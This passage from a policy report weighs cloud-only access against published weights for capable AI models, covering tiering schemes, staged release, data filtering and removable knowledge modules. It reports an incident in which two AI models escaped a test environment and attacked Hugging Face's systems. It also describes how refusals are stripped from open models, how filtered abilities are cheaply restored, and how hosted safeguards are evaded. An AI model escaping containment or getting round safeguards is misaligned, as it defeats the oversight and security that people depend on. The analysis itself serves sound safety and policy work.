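- **Autonomy.** This runs from level 0, where the system only answers prompts, to level 4, where it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is running. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3.
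- **Domain.** The same ability can do more damage in biological design or critical infrastructure than elsewhere.
- **Usage and safety.** The body looks at what the developer offers the system for and at the evidence that it is safe.

The overall tier is the highest of the tiers assigned on the four scales: T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S). Suppose a developer offers the exploit writer as a teaching aid, and it rates 3 for capability, 1 for autonomy, 2 for domain and 1 for usage. It goes into Tier 3 because its harmless purpose does not offset its dangerous capability.

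The same rule can also put a fairly weak model in Tier 3. A model offered for running part of a power grid falls there because of its intended use alone, even if it cannot write exploits. A law that kept everything in Tier 3 in the cloud would therefore also cover models without dangerous capabilities. Tier 3 access comes with logging and revocation, which are hard to arrange on a network with no outside connection.

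Toh and Jain also express the limit on access mathematically. X is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous download. R is the expected harm, which depends on the system's capability, autonomy and domain, and on how much control remains as X rises and control weakens. The regulator sets a maximum tolerable harm, R_max, and the developer may offer the broadest access that keeps R at or below it. A model that stays within the limit as a hosted service could exceed it if offered for anonymous download.

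This formula expresses the core of the cloud-only argument, but it omits the benefits of open weights. Toh and Jain recognise those benefits and designed the lower tiers to preserve them. But once a model exceeds R_max, even a very large benefit would not justify publishing it. The formula also omits similar models that people can already download, so the regulator would have to allow for them when estimating R.

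### Who has to prove what

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works on the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. In a letter to NTIA, MIRI (2024) proposed that developers release a model's weights only if they can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm. To gain that confidence about misuse, evaluators would use every feasible method of improving the model and try to get its help with dangerous tasks. The model would pass only if these attempts failed and the evaluators had good reason to think they had drawn out its full abilities.

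That is a high standard, and MIRI thought no existing method could meet it for powerful models. New ways of prompting or fine-tuning a model can reveal abilities that testers missed. Taken literally, the principle would keep the weights of every sufficiently powerful model private until testing improved. MIRI did not apply it so strictly to the models of 2024, which it considered too weak to cause a catastrophe. It saw their value to outside researchers as an important reason to make them more open.

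The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose the exploit writer fails against well-defended software, but the testers suspect that more fine-tuning would change the result. Under MIRI's principle, the developer could not publish the weights, because it could not be confident that they were safe. Toh and Jain would also put the burden on the developer, by giving the model the narrowest access its tier allows or moving it up a tier until the developer supplied better evidence. *Beyond the Binary* similarly makes openness depend on demonstrated safety.

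Seger and colleagues ask developers to assess risks thoroughly, including by testing fine-tuned versions of the model. They recommend withholding the weights if developers find a significant threat that the benefits do not outweigh. This recommendation leaves more room for judgement when the tests are inconclusive. Shevlane sets no standard of proof, though a provider that hosts its model can correct a mistaken decision more easily than one that has released the weights.

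In 2024, NTIA advised acting only once the risks crossed set thresholds, which puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. If a test were inconclusive, the developer would still be free to publish.

Irreversibility is a good reason to put the burden on the developer, but only when the possible harm is very large. Nobody can prove that a model, or most other software, will never help a criminal. MIRI justifies this burden by arguing that developers should not be allowed to impose extreme risks on people without their consent. To rely on that argument, a regulator would first need some evidence that an extreme risk is plausible.

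### Whether the conclusion follows

Both sides largely agree that published weights cannot be recalled. The rest of the case for cloud-only access depends on disputed facts: how much a model adds to what attackers can already do, how often people get past hosted safeguards, and how many legitimate users need the weights themselves.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the harm avoided outweighs the burden on users whom hosted access serves badly, and if the hosted version is safe enough to offer. A provider with the means of control can still fail to stop a skilled attacker, and it cannot recall an exploit that the attacker has already received. If a model could help cause a pandemic and its filters were unreliable, the same concern about mass harm would be a reason not to offer it at all.

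The argument is more persuasive as a case for delaying the release of model weights. Suppose there is a 2% chance that publishing the exploit-writing model's weights would lead to $50 billion of damage, and that hosting the model in the cloud for a year would reveal whether the danger was real. Waiting would avoid an expected loss of $1 billion (0.02 × $50 billion), so it would be worthwhile if open weights would bring users less than $1 billion of extra benefit during that year.

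Waiting to publish a model would achieve much less if hosted use revealed little about what people could do with a fine-tuned copy, or if another company published a similar model after two months. Waiting also makes sense only while there is more to learn or defences are still improving. Seger and colleagues say that some models are too risky to publish "at least initially", and expect that better defences could make them safe to publish later.

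### Restraint or law

The premises concern what a responsible developer should do. A case for a law also has to show that developers will not do this voluntarily, that the law can reach enough of those who publish, and that regulators will not make worse mistakes than developers.

Supporters have good reasons to doubt voluntary restraint. MIRI warns that competition can lead companies to neglect safety, and Seger and colleagues add that developers may choose friendly outside assessors. One company's caution also does not bind another. If five companies can build an AI that writes exploits and four withhold it, the fifth can still make it available to everyone. *Beyond the Binary* gives a partial example from 2025. Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated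 R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The example is only partial because those benchmarks do not measure the danger that worried Anthropic.

A national law can bind all five companies only if they are within its jurisdiction. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a ban could also work through the websites that distribute models and the cloud companies that run them. Toh and Jain, who want regulators to manage access, still expect leaks and publication in some countries. They claim only that their system would make the spread of frontier models harder and less frequent.

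In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) have since offered another reason for a law. They want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development and use, and they consider limits on open releases essential to most plans for doing so. They see no technical obstacle to such limits. If powerful weights had already spread, enforcing a halt might require governments to monitor personal computers too. This argument for acting early will mainly persuade people who think governments may one day need to order a halt.

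It is possible to accept most of the premises and still reject a ban, as Anthropic does, for example. The argument supports restraint by a developer that alone has a dangerous capability, and a law when several developers are close to having it and the law can reach them. A developer acting voluntarily can still give the weights to a grid operator it trusts, but under a cloud-only law that operator would need an exemption.

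## The case for keeping capable models downloadable

Defenders of open weights accept that nobody can recall a published model. They argue that a ban on publishing would still do more harm than good, because honest users would lose access to models while criminals found substitutes, and a few companies would control an important technology. Their best-known statement is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that many other companies signed.

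The letter appeared on 24 July 2026, soon after the debut of Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Chinese model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration had been considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs over alleged distillation. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories at the launch. The Next Web reported that OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed, joined over the weekend. By 30 July the total had passed 230, according to *Responsibility follows control*. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign. MacCarthy gives the campaign part of the credit for the apparent exclusion of open-weight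 models from the government's voluntary safety reviews.

### What the signatories claim

Much of the letter is about economics. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on an open-weight model without training their own or paying frontier-model prices for every task. Many companies can run and adapt the same model, so they compete in cloud services, chips and applications. Customers keep control of their data and of whatever they add to the model. For example, a hospital that has fine-tuned a downloaded model still has its version if the supplier raises prices or closes.

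The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that many teams with open models will find and fix more security flaws than a few companies would. They add that closed models can be unsafe too, since attackers can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. If everyone relies on a handful of closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

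The signatories admit that developers lose control of the weights they release, but they consider prohibition the wrong response. They prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that he agreed with much of this. He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses, but he disputed the claims about safety.

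### Three arguments that can stand alone

Defenders of open weights often fail to distinguish three arguments: that openness makes models safer, that a ban would not work, and that concentrated control is itself a danger. Each could be right even if the other two were wrong.

Banning downloads of a model that writes exploits would make software less safe if defenders would gain more from the model than attackers. This would be true even if the ban worked because only one company in the world could build the model, and nobody abused the resulting control because a trustworthy public body ran the hosted version. If attackers would gain more, and people were content to rely on a few providers, a ban would still achieve little if a foreign company published an equally good model the following week. If attackers would gain more and the ban kept every copy off the market, everyone who needed the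 model would depend on whoever hosted it.

The claim that a ban would fail is hard to reconcile with the worry about concentrated control, because a ban that cannot stop models from spreading cannot give a few companies control over them. Both views can hold only if honest users would obey the ban and criminals would evade it. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that this would happen, with an American ban stopping legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights.

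### Whether broad access favours defenders

An incident from the month of the letter supports its claim about defence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The company's staff wanted to use a model to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hosted frontier models blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and none of the credentials in the log left the company.

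The intruders were two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). So closed models carried out the attack, and the safeguards on other closed models hindered the investigation.

The incident is weaker evidence against a cloud-only rule. A model can read an attack log without being able to write new exploits, as long as it doesn't refuse to process malicious code. A rule aimed at models that can write exploits might therefore have left GLM-5.2 downloadable. A hosted model with looser filters for vetted defenders could also have helped. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes OpenAI's version of this, Trusted Access for Cyber, which the company said it was scaling to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. But Hugging Face would still have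 had to send sensitive data to another company during a break-in. Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable local model ready in advance, but added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Broad access may also help attackers more than defenders. An attacker needs only one successful exploit, whereas a defender has to guard against all of them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites early expert polling suggesting that AI may favour offence, at least in the short term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools without standard ways to check their quality, while attackers face no such constraint.

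#### Who gains most from a release

Even if defenders and attackers find a model equally useful, they may not gain equally from its release, because some of them would have obtained something similar anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* puts this into a simple model. Each group finds a substitute for a withheld model at a steady rate of λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights gives the group access at once. If the capability has usefulness q, the expected gain from release at time t is

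ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

The paper's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and at 0.70 for defenders. The attackers would therefore wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute, and the defenders 1.43 years. At one year, release adds 0.39q to the attackers' expected capability and 0.50q to the defenders'. On these numbers, withholding the model delays defenders more than it delays the attackers governments fear most.

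The result changes once opportunistic attackers are included. They are unlikely to find a substitute, so their λ is close to zero and release gives them nearly all of q. Suppose a unit of capability does as much good with defenders as it does harm with sophisticated attackers. Release would then improve security only if opportunistic attackers did less than about 11% as much harm with each unit as sophisticated attackers do (0.50 − 0.39), even before counting the disadvantage that the weights can never be withdrawn.

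These rates are assumed rather than measured. When the paper varied them along with its other inputs, each of the four release policies it compared, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, was best under some combination of values. The signatories' claim about defenders could therefore hold for some capabilities but not others.

#### Amodei's reply on biology

Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and biology is his main example. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines. A software company can release a patch as soon as it has one, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to millions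 of people.

The signatories do not rebut this, because their argument about defence covers only cybersecurity. Amodei does not consider his own view settled. He wants to settle the question for each model by testing it rigorously before release.

#### Whether openness makes the models themselves safer

On safety, Lambert and Xu (2026) also argue in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that more people can find and correct a model's faults if its weights are public. They quote a saying from open-source software, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The saying applies well to the programs that run a model, but less well to the weights, which researchers can study but not read like source code.

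### Whether a ban would work

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open weights may reduce what authorities can see without reducing the risk in proportion. Gomes expects activity to move to places where oversight is weaker, with some people using unapproved AI tools in secret, some countries becoming more dependent on foreign clouds, and other users moving to providers outside Western regulation. Gomes compares weights to 1990s encryption software, which spread despite American export controls because anyone could copy it. Centrifuges for enriching uranium are easier to control because they are physical objects that inspectors can trace.

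Gomes's evidence includes the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These figures show that people get round prohibitions, but neither concerns a restriction on model weights.

The claim about visibility also has a problem, because nobody can currently monitor a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines. Suppose there are 100 such companies, and a cloud-only rule moves 70 of them to hosted services and 30 to foreign download sites. Somebody could then monitor the 70 that moved to hosted services. Visibility would fall only if the rule also drove away enough users who could already be monitored, such as those running open-weight models on American clouds, to outweigh that gain.

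Gomes applies the paradox to restriction "without governed alternatives", and expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more activity where auditors can reach it. A cloud-only rule with affordable access would come close to that, so the paradox is a stronger argument against a ban with no such alternative than against this kind of rule. Gomes would rather leave weights open and build tamper-resistant checks into AI chips, but concedes that older chips would keep running for years with few or no checks.

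MacCarthy opposes a ban on open models as a class, but he rejects the idea that a ban on dangerous ones would be futile. Governments outlaw guns and child sexual abuse images although some criminals still get them, and he thinks a ban would likewise push dangerous models underground, where ordinary users would not go. This argument is strong for opportunistic attackers, who may not look very hard for a copy, but weak for a state agency or a well-funded gang, which needs to find only one.

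#### Ceding leadership in open models

Even if a ban did not stop open models from spreading, it could change which countries they come from. Brookings argues that American rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and cede leadership in open models to other countries. People around the world adopt the best models they can get, so if American companies could not publish strong models, foreign users would build on Chinese ones. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* adds that the country whose models others build on would gain lasting influence over security and technical standards.

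Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security. They reached that share while the United States let its companies publish freely, so regulation did not cause China's lead, though it could widen it. China's draft catalogue would grant automatic licences for most open releases, which suggests that China would not follow an American ban. However, this argument is about American interests. Other governments might not mind which country leads, and if several countries adopted a rule together, none of them would be at such a disadvantage.

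### Control in few hands

The argument about concentrated control can hold even if open models are unsafe. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a trade-off in which open weights prevent gatekeepers from abusing their position but also let anyone use the model, including for attacks.

Lambert and Xu made their case a week after the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. They call Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and object that Anthropic had reduced the abilities of its most advanced model when people used it to improve someone else's. Brookings warns that a few dominant companies could also capture their regulators and obtain rules that keep newcomers out.

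Open weights only partly solve this problem. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) warned in *Open-Access AI* that they are no panacea for democratisation or accountability. Hardware is one limit. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 18 processors, while gpt-oss-120b fits on one of the same size. For a model as large as Kimi K3, open weights mostly give people a choice of hosts. A cloud-only rule with several certified hosts would preserve some of that choice, although a single government order could still bind all the hosts.

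### What counts against a narrower rule

The economic case would be much weaker against a rule that covered only models that had, in tests, produced working exploits against well-defended software or given substantial help with a biological weapon. The signatories want organisations to keep frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and use efficient, specialised ones everywhere else. Those smaller models would mostly remain downloadable. Some defenders of openness also leave room for such a rule. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, and Lambert and Xu think the security implications of open models at the frontier are worth monitoring.

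A narrow rule could become a broad one, though, because models that can write exploits are usually good general-purpose models too. If most new models can write exploits two years from now, a fixed threshold would keep all of those in the cloud, and the arguments about access, competition and American leadership would apply to it almost as much as to a blanket ban.

The other arguments apply however few models the rule covers. A narrow rule, like a broad one, fails once somebody beyond its reach publishes an equivalent model, although governments may find it easier to agree on a short list of dangers than on open models in general. Concentrated control becomes a greater worry, because the rule would reserve the most powerful capabilities for a few hosts and the governments that can give them orders. That is a serious drawback in cybersecurity, where defenders want the same capability that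 the rule restricts. It is probably easier to accept in biology, where far fewer people have a legitimate use for the dangerous capability and defences take much longer to build.

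## Proposals to decide by testing, staged release or separating the dangerous part

Some proposals avoid a fixed choice between cloud-only access and open weights. Anthropic wants the choice for each model to depend on test results. Thinking Machines Lab, a company that publishes open-weight models, wants to widen access in steps. Researchers are trying to separate dangerous abilities from the rest of a model, so that a developer could publish most of it and keep only the dangerous part on its own servers.

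### Mandatory testing, and what happens to a model that fails

On 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He sees no security benefit in stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for hacking, biology and alignment (whether the model reliably does what its developers intend). He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

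Amodei did not say what should happen when a model fails. Suppose the law bans releasing a model in the form that failed, and two companies submit models that are equally good at writing exploits. One company plans to host its model, and the other plans to publish its model's weights. As under the European code of practice, the hosted model could pass because of its filters and monitoring, while the open model could fail because attackers can remove its refusals. The second company could then host its model with safeguards, keep it in-house, remove the dangerous ability and try again, or wait for better defences.

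For models like these, mandatory testing would work as a cloud-only rule applied one model at a time. That is consistent with Amodei's denial that he wants to ban open weights as a category. It is also fairer than a category ban, because the developer of an open-weight model could show that the model is safe, and a hosted model with weak safeguards could also fail. But for a company whose best models kept failing, the effect would be nearly the same as a category ban.

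Testers will sometimes pass a model they should have failed. Since nobody can recall published weights, lawmakers who require the same tests for open and closed models would still have reason to require a wider safety margin before weights are published.

Amodei also thinks that testing has to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because they threaten China too. Agreement on AI that writes exploits may be harder to reach, since governments use exploits themselves. However, China's draft catalogue classifies AI that generates malicious code as too dangerous to export.

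### Widening access in stages

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 but held back the weights of the smaller Inkling-Small until it had finished testing.

According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company ran its own evaluations and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. It also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. Even these versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models did, so the company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk. A determined attacker might go further and train a model to be better at hacking, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss.

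Comparing a new model with those already available makes sense for a company behind the frontier. As a general rule, however, it allows each new model to be slightly more dangerous than the last, and a series of such releases can add up to a large increase in danger. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

For more dangerous models, the company proposes to widen access in stages, starting with a limited group of users on a monitored API. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step, how to deal with uncertainty, what should halt the process, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready. The last column of the table therefore only illustrates how the process might work for the exploit-writing model.

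| Stage | What it is for | Evidence that might justify wider access |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted use for selected defenders | Finding and patching flaws before attackers can use the model | Maintainers of important software have checked their code with the model and distributed the patches |
| Hosted fine-tuning for vetted defenders | Building tools that detect attacks and repair code | The new tools stop most of the attacks that the model can produce |
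| Access to the model's internals for vetted safety researchers | Learning how safeguards fail and how capable the model could become | Further training does not make the model much better at writing exploits |
| Monitored access for the public | Seeing how people try to misuse the model | Defenders cope with the misuse that gets past the safeguards |
| Published weights | Letting anyone run, study and change the model | No later stage, and no way back |

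The stages need not follow in strict order, and a model may never reach the last one. Hosted fine-tuning, which Shevlane also suggested, is the most useful addition to an ordinary API, because the provider can learn what modified versions can do without releasing the weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage too.

Giving defenders early access to the exploit-writing model could help them clear a backlog of old flaws, like the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. But programmers keep writing new software with new flaws, and many machines never receive their patches. If the developer published the weights after six months, attackers could use the model against everything written since. Defenders would be ready only if software companies routinely ran an equally good model on each new version before shipping it. The number of flaws patched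 so far is a poor measure of whether companies do this.

The stages are also hard to time. Thinking Machines wants them to move fast enough that what defenders learn stays relevant, but hurried stages produce less evidence. Inkling's release does not show whether the plan works, because the company published the model's weights and opened it for hosted fine-tuning at the same time. It could do so because stronger open-weight models already existed.

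#### Downloads for approved researchers

*Beyond the Binary*, which the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations finished in July 2025 and reissued in February 2026, also rejects a single rule for all models. Most would stay open. For a frontier model that exceeds safety thresholds but is valuable to science, the authors suggest letting credentialed researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to health data. Other people could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. The authors accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

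They are somewhat more specific than Thinking Machines about evidence. They want public AI safety institutes to set risk thresholds, and they recommend safety cases, in which a developer makes a precise claim about safety, supplies evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the exploit writer, the claim might be that a skilled team with $100,000 of computing could not get the model to break into well-defended software. A model that was good at writing exploits would fail this test, and the developer would have to look for a narrower tier.

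The Thinking Machines plan widens access to one model over time. *Beyond the Binary* mainly matches models to users, though a model's tier could change as safeguards improve. The verified download conflicts most directly with a cloud-only rule. A university group could study and retrain the exploit-writing model on its own machines, but a leak from any one group would have the same effect as publication. If 50 groups held copies and each had a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% (1 − 0.99^50). Health data can leak too, but it does not give the thief a working tool for attacking other people. Verified downloads therefore suit models that are moderately dangerous, or that will soon have public equivalents, better than the most dangerous ones.

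### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer would not have to choose between hosting and publishing if it could publish a version of the model that lacked the dangerous ability. Teaching a finished model to refuse does not achieve this, because the ability is still there. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent a model from learning about biological threats in the first place. They worked in four steps:

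1. A language model drew up a list of warning terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to such threats.
2. A program searched the training documents for these terms. About 92% contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set.
3. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the other documents. In a milder version, a classifier reread the flagged documents from the last phase of training and rescued the harmless ones.
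4. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and trained an unfiltered model for comparison.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about threat-related biology, and in one format they did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Even with the classifier, filtering needed less than 1% of the computing used for training.

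The researchers then attacked their models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Even so, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to undo the filtering would cost an attacker less than $100 if a suitable dataset were available. O'Brien and colleagues expect the dataset to be the real obstacle. The harmless research material they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

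Data left out of training are sometimes easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences but left out those from viruses. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left them about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing sequences, which are in public databases, restored its ability to predict viral proteins and cost $80 or less.

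Filtered models can also use missing information that a user supplies. Those in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about threats when the prompt included a summary of the relevant paper. Circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, prevented this, but none of the defences the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. They point out that an attacker who can find the right papers could read them without a model. But a strong model could still explain the papers to a novice, so filtering protects best against the misuse of knowledge that is hard to find.

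#### Attempts to make the removal last

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later improved on document filtering by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and token filtering did less damage to neighbouring subjects such as biology. An unfiltered model could match the performance of their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

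Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the documents and then used some of the rejected ones against the model. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they adjusted the weights once to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to restore the model's performance, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. But that is only about 0.01% of the amount of text used to train the model. (The figure is not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, where the researchers measured answers to questions instead of the prediction of text.)

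*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a mathematical example of a model that has taken in no information from a harmful dataset but can acquire the dangerous ability in a single training step. Showing that a developer left out the dangerous documents therefore does not prove that the model is safe to publish. A regulator would have to see how the model held up when skilled people tried to retrain it.

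### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable module

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A company that wanted to publish a filtered model and host a complete one would have to train both, which is very expensive at the frontier. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, who work mainly at AE Studio and Anthropic, have developed a way to get both from one training run. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules:

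1. The developer adds a small module to every layer of the model for each dangerous subject. A module is a group of extra artificial neurons with their own weights.
2. When the model trains on ordinary text, its general weights learn as usual. From time to time the developer also switches on a random module, so that the model gets used to working with or without it.
3. When the model trains on virology, for example, it uses both the general weights and the virology module to make predictions. The module always learns from the text, but the general weights learn from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
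4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, and most of what the model learned specifically about virology goes with it.

The main experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general material and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each of these four subjects had its own module, which allows 16 combinations of abilities. Deleting a module hurt performance on its subject about as much as filtering did, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

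The researchers also fine-tuned the reduced models on about half a million tokens from each missing subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, whereas a model treated with an unlearning method after training largely recovered the ability. The attack was fairly weak, and the researchers expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could restore part of the ability.

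GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels, which can easily happen with text from the internet. The filtered model was as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, while GRAM was only as good as one 60% of the way through. This is probably because once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text.

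In further tests with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger reduced models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects. But Roland and colleagues add that the larger reduced models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones. That matters for regulation because a regulator needs to know whether a model can help somebody build a weapon, regardless of how much more the complete version would have helped.

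If GRAM worked at the frontier, the developer of the exploit writer could publish a general model without the hacking module and host the complete version for vetted defenders. A cloud-only rule for hacking would no longer prevent the release of the rest of the model. But GRAM is far from ready for this. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used it in any Claude model and may never do so. The researchers also do not yet know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

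### Whether hacking can be separated from programming

Separating out the dangerous part is most plausible for narrow biological knowledge. Thinking Machines argues that much of this knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, and that a model learns them from particular documents. A developer can look for those documents and remove them from the training data. The company concedes that a capable model might work out some of the missing facts by general reasoning. None of the experiments above rules this out, because they used models far weaker than those at the frontier.

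Exploit writing overlaps much more with ordinary work. To write an exploit, a model has to understand how a program uses memory, predict what it will do with unexpected input, and test and correct its own code. Programmers need the same skills to fix bugs. In an update on safeguards, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses coding as its example of an ability useful for both legitimate work and attacks.

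GRAM's cybersecurity module provides little evidence about this problem. The researchers trained the module on research papers about security, networks and operating systems, but trained the general part of the model on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. They measured how well the model predicted text from such papers and did not test whether it could write an exploit. Deleting the module from a much stronger model might make it worse at discussing security research but leave it able to break into a server.

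Anthropic's commercial models provide more direct evidence. According to ITPro, the company tried to hold down hacking ability while training Claude Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found that the resulting model was better overall than its predecessor but about as good at hacking. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic avoided training on hacking tasks, but Quartz (2026) reports that the model's hacking ability rose anyway as it improved in general. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but produced working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13.

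These results suggest that the ability to find flaws comes almost automatically with programming skill, while the ability to turn them into exploits depends more on specific training. The second conclusion is less certain because Opus 5 may simply be a smaller model. It costs half as much as Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5. But its general abilities do not seem to lag in the same way. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 5*, it is comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many evaluations and ahead on some.

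A model that finds flaws but rarely exploits them might look like a good candidate for publication. Defenders could use it to repair their software, though they would lack the working exploits that show which flaws are serious. Attackers would also get a list of flaws, but would need another tool or a skilled person to exploit them.

But Anthropic kept Opus 5's weights private, so nobody outside the company could supply the training it left out. If the weights were public, an attacker could give the model thousands of flawed programs, run each exploit it wrote, and reward the ones that worked. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so this training would need no secret documents and no expert to mark the answers. Checking a biological protocol, by contrast, takes a laboratory. Training the model to write exploits would still take skill and, for a large model, a lot of computing. OpenAI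 tried to turn gpt-oss into a dangerous hacker, and the model stayed below OpenAI's threshold, but it started from a much lower level than Opus 5.

The law could let a developer publish a model with a dangerous ability removed if independent testers, working with a realistic attacker's budget, failed to restore that ability. A model without threat-related biology might pass if the testers assumed an amateur attacker with a few hundred dollars and no special dataset. It would probably fail if they assumed a team that could spend $200,000 on data. A model with reduced exploit-writing ability might fail before the testers retrained it at all. Anthropic left hacking out of the training of Opus 4.8, yet CyberScoop reports that, without its safeguards, the model produced a full working exploit for the Firefox browser in 8.8% of trials. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker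 would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one working exploit in ten attempts.

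## How much misuse cloud serving prevents

Hosted safeguards make misuse slower and easier to trace, but they do not reliably stop a skilled attacker. The best-defended services can take an expert hours to break, but anyone can cheaply strip the refusals from a downloaded model. How much harm the safeguards prevent depends on the field. Spies have already used a hosted model to break into computer systems. In biology, the evidence that models help novices is stronger for computer work than for laboratory work.

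### Refusals and filters

Someone who wants to misuse a hosted model has to open an account, get a harmful request past the model's trained refusals and the filters, and finish before the provider notices and bans the account. Companies publish far more about refusals and filters than about how they screen new accounts or detect and ban misusers.

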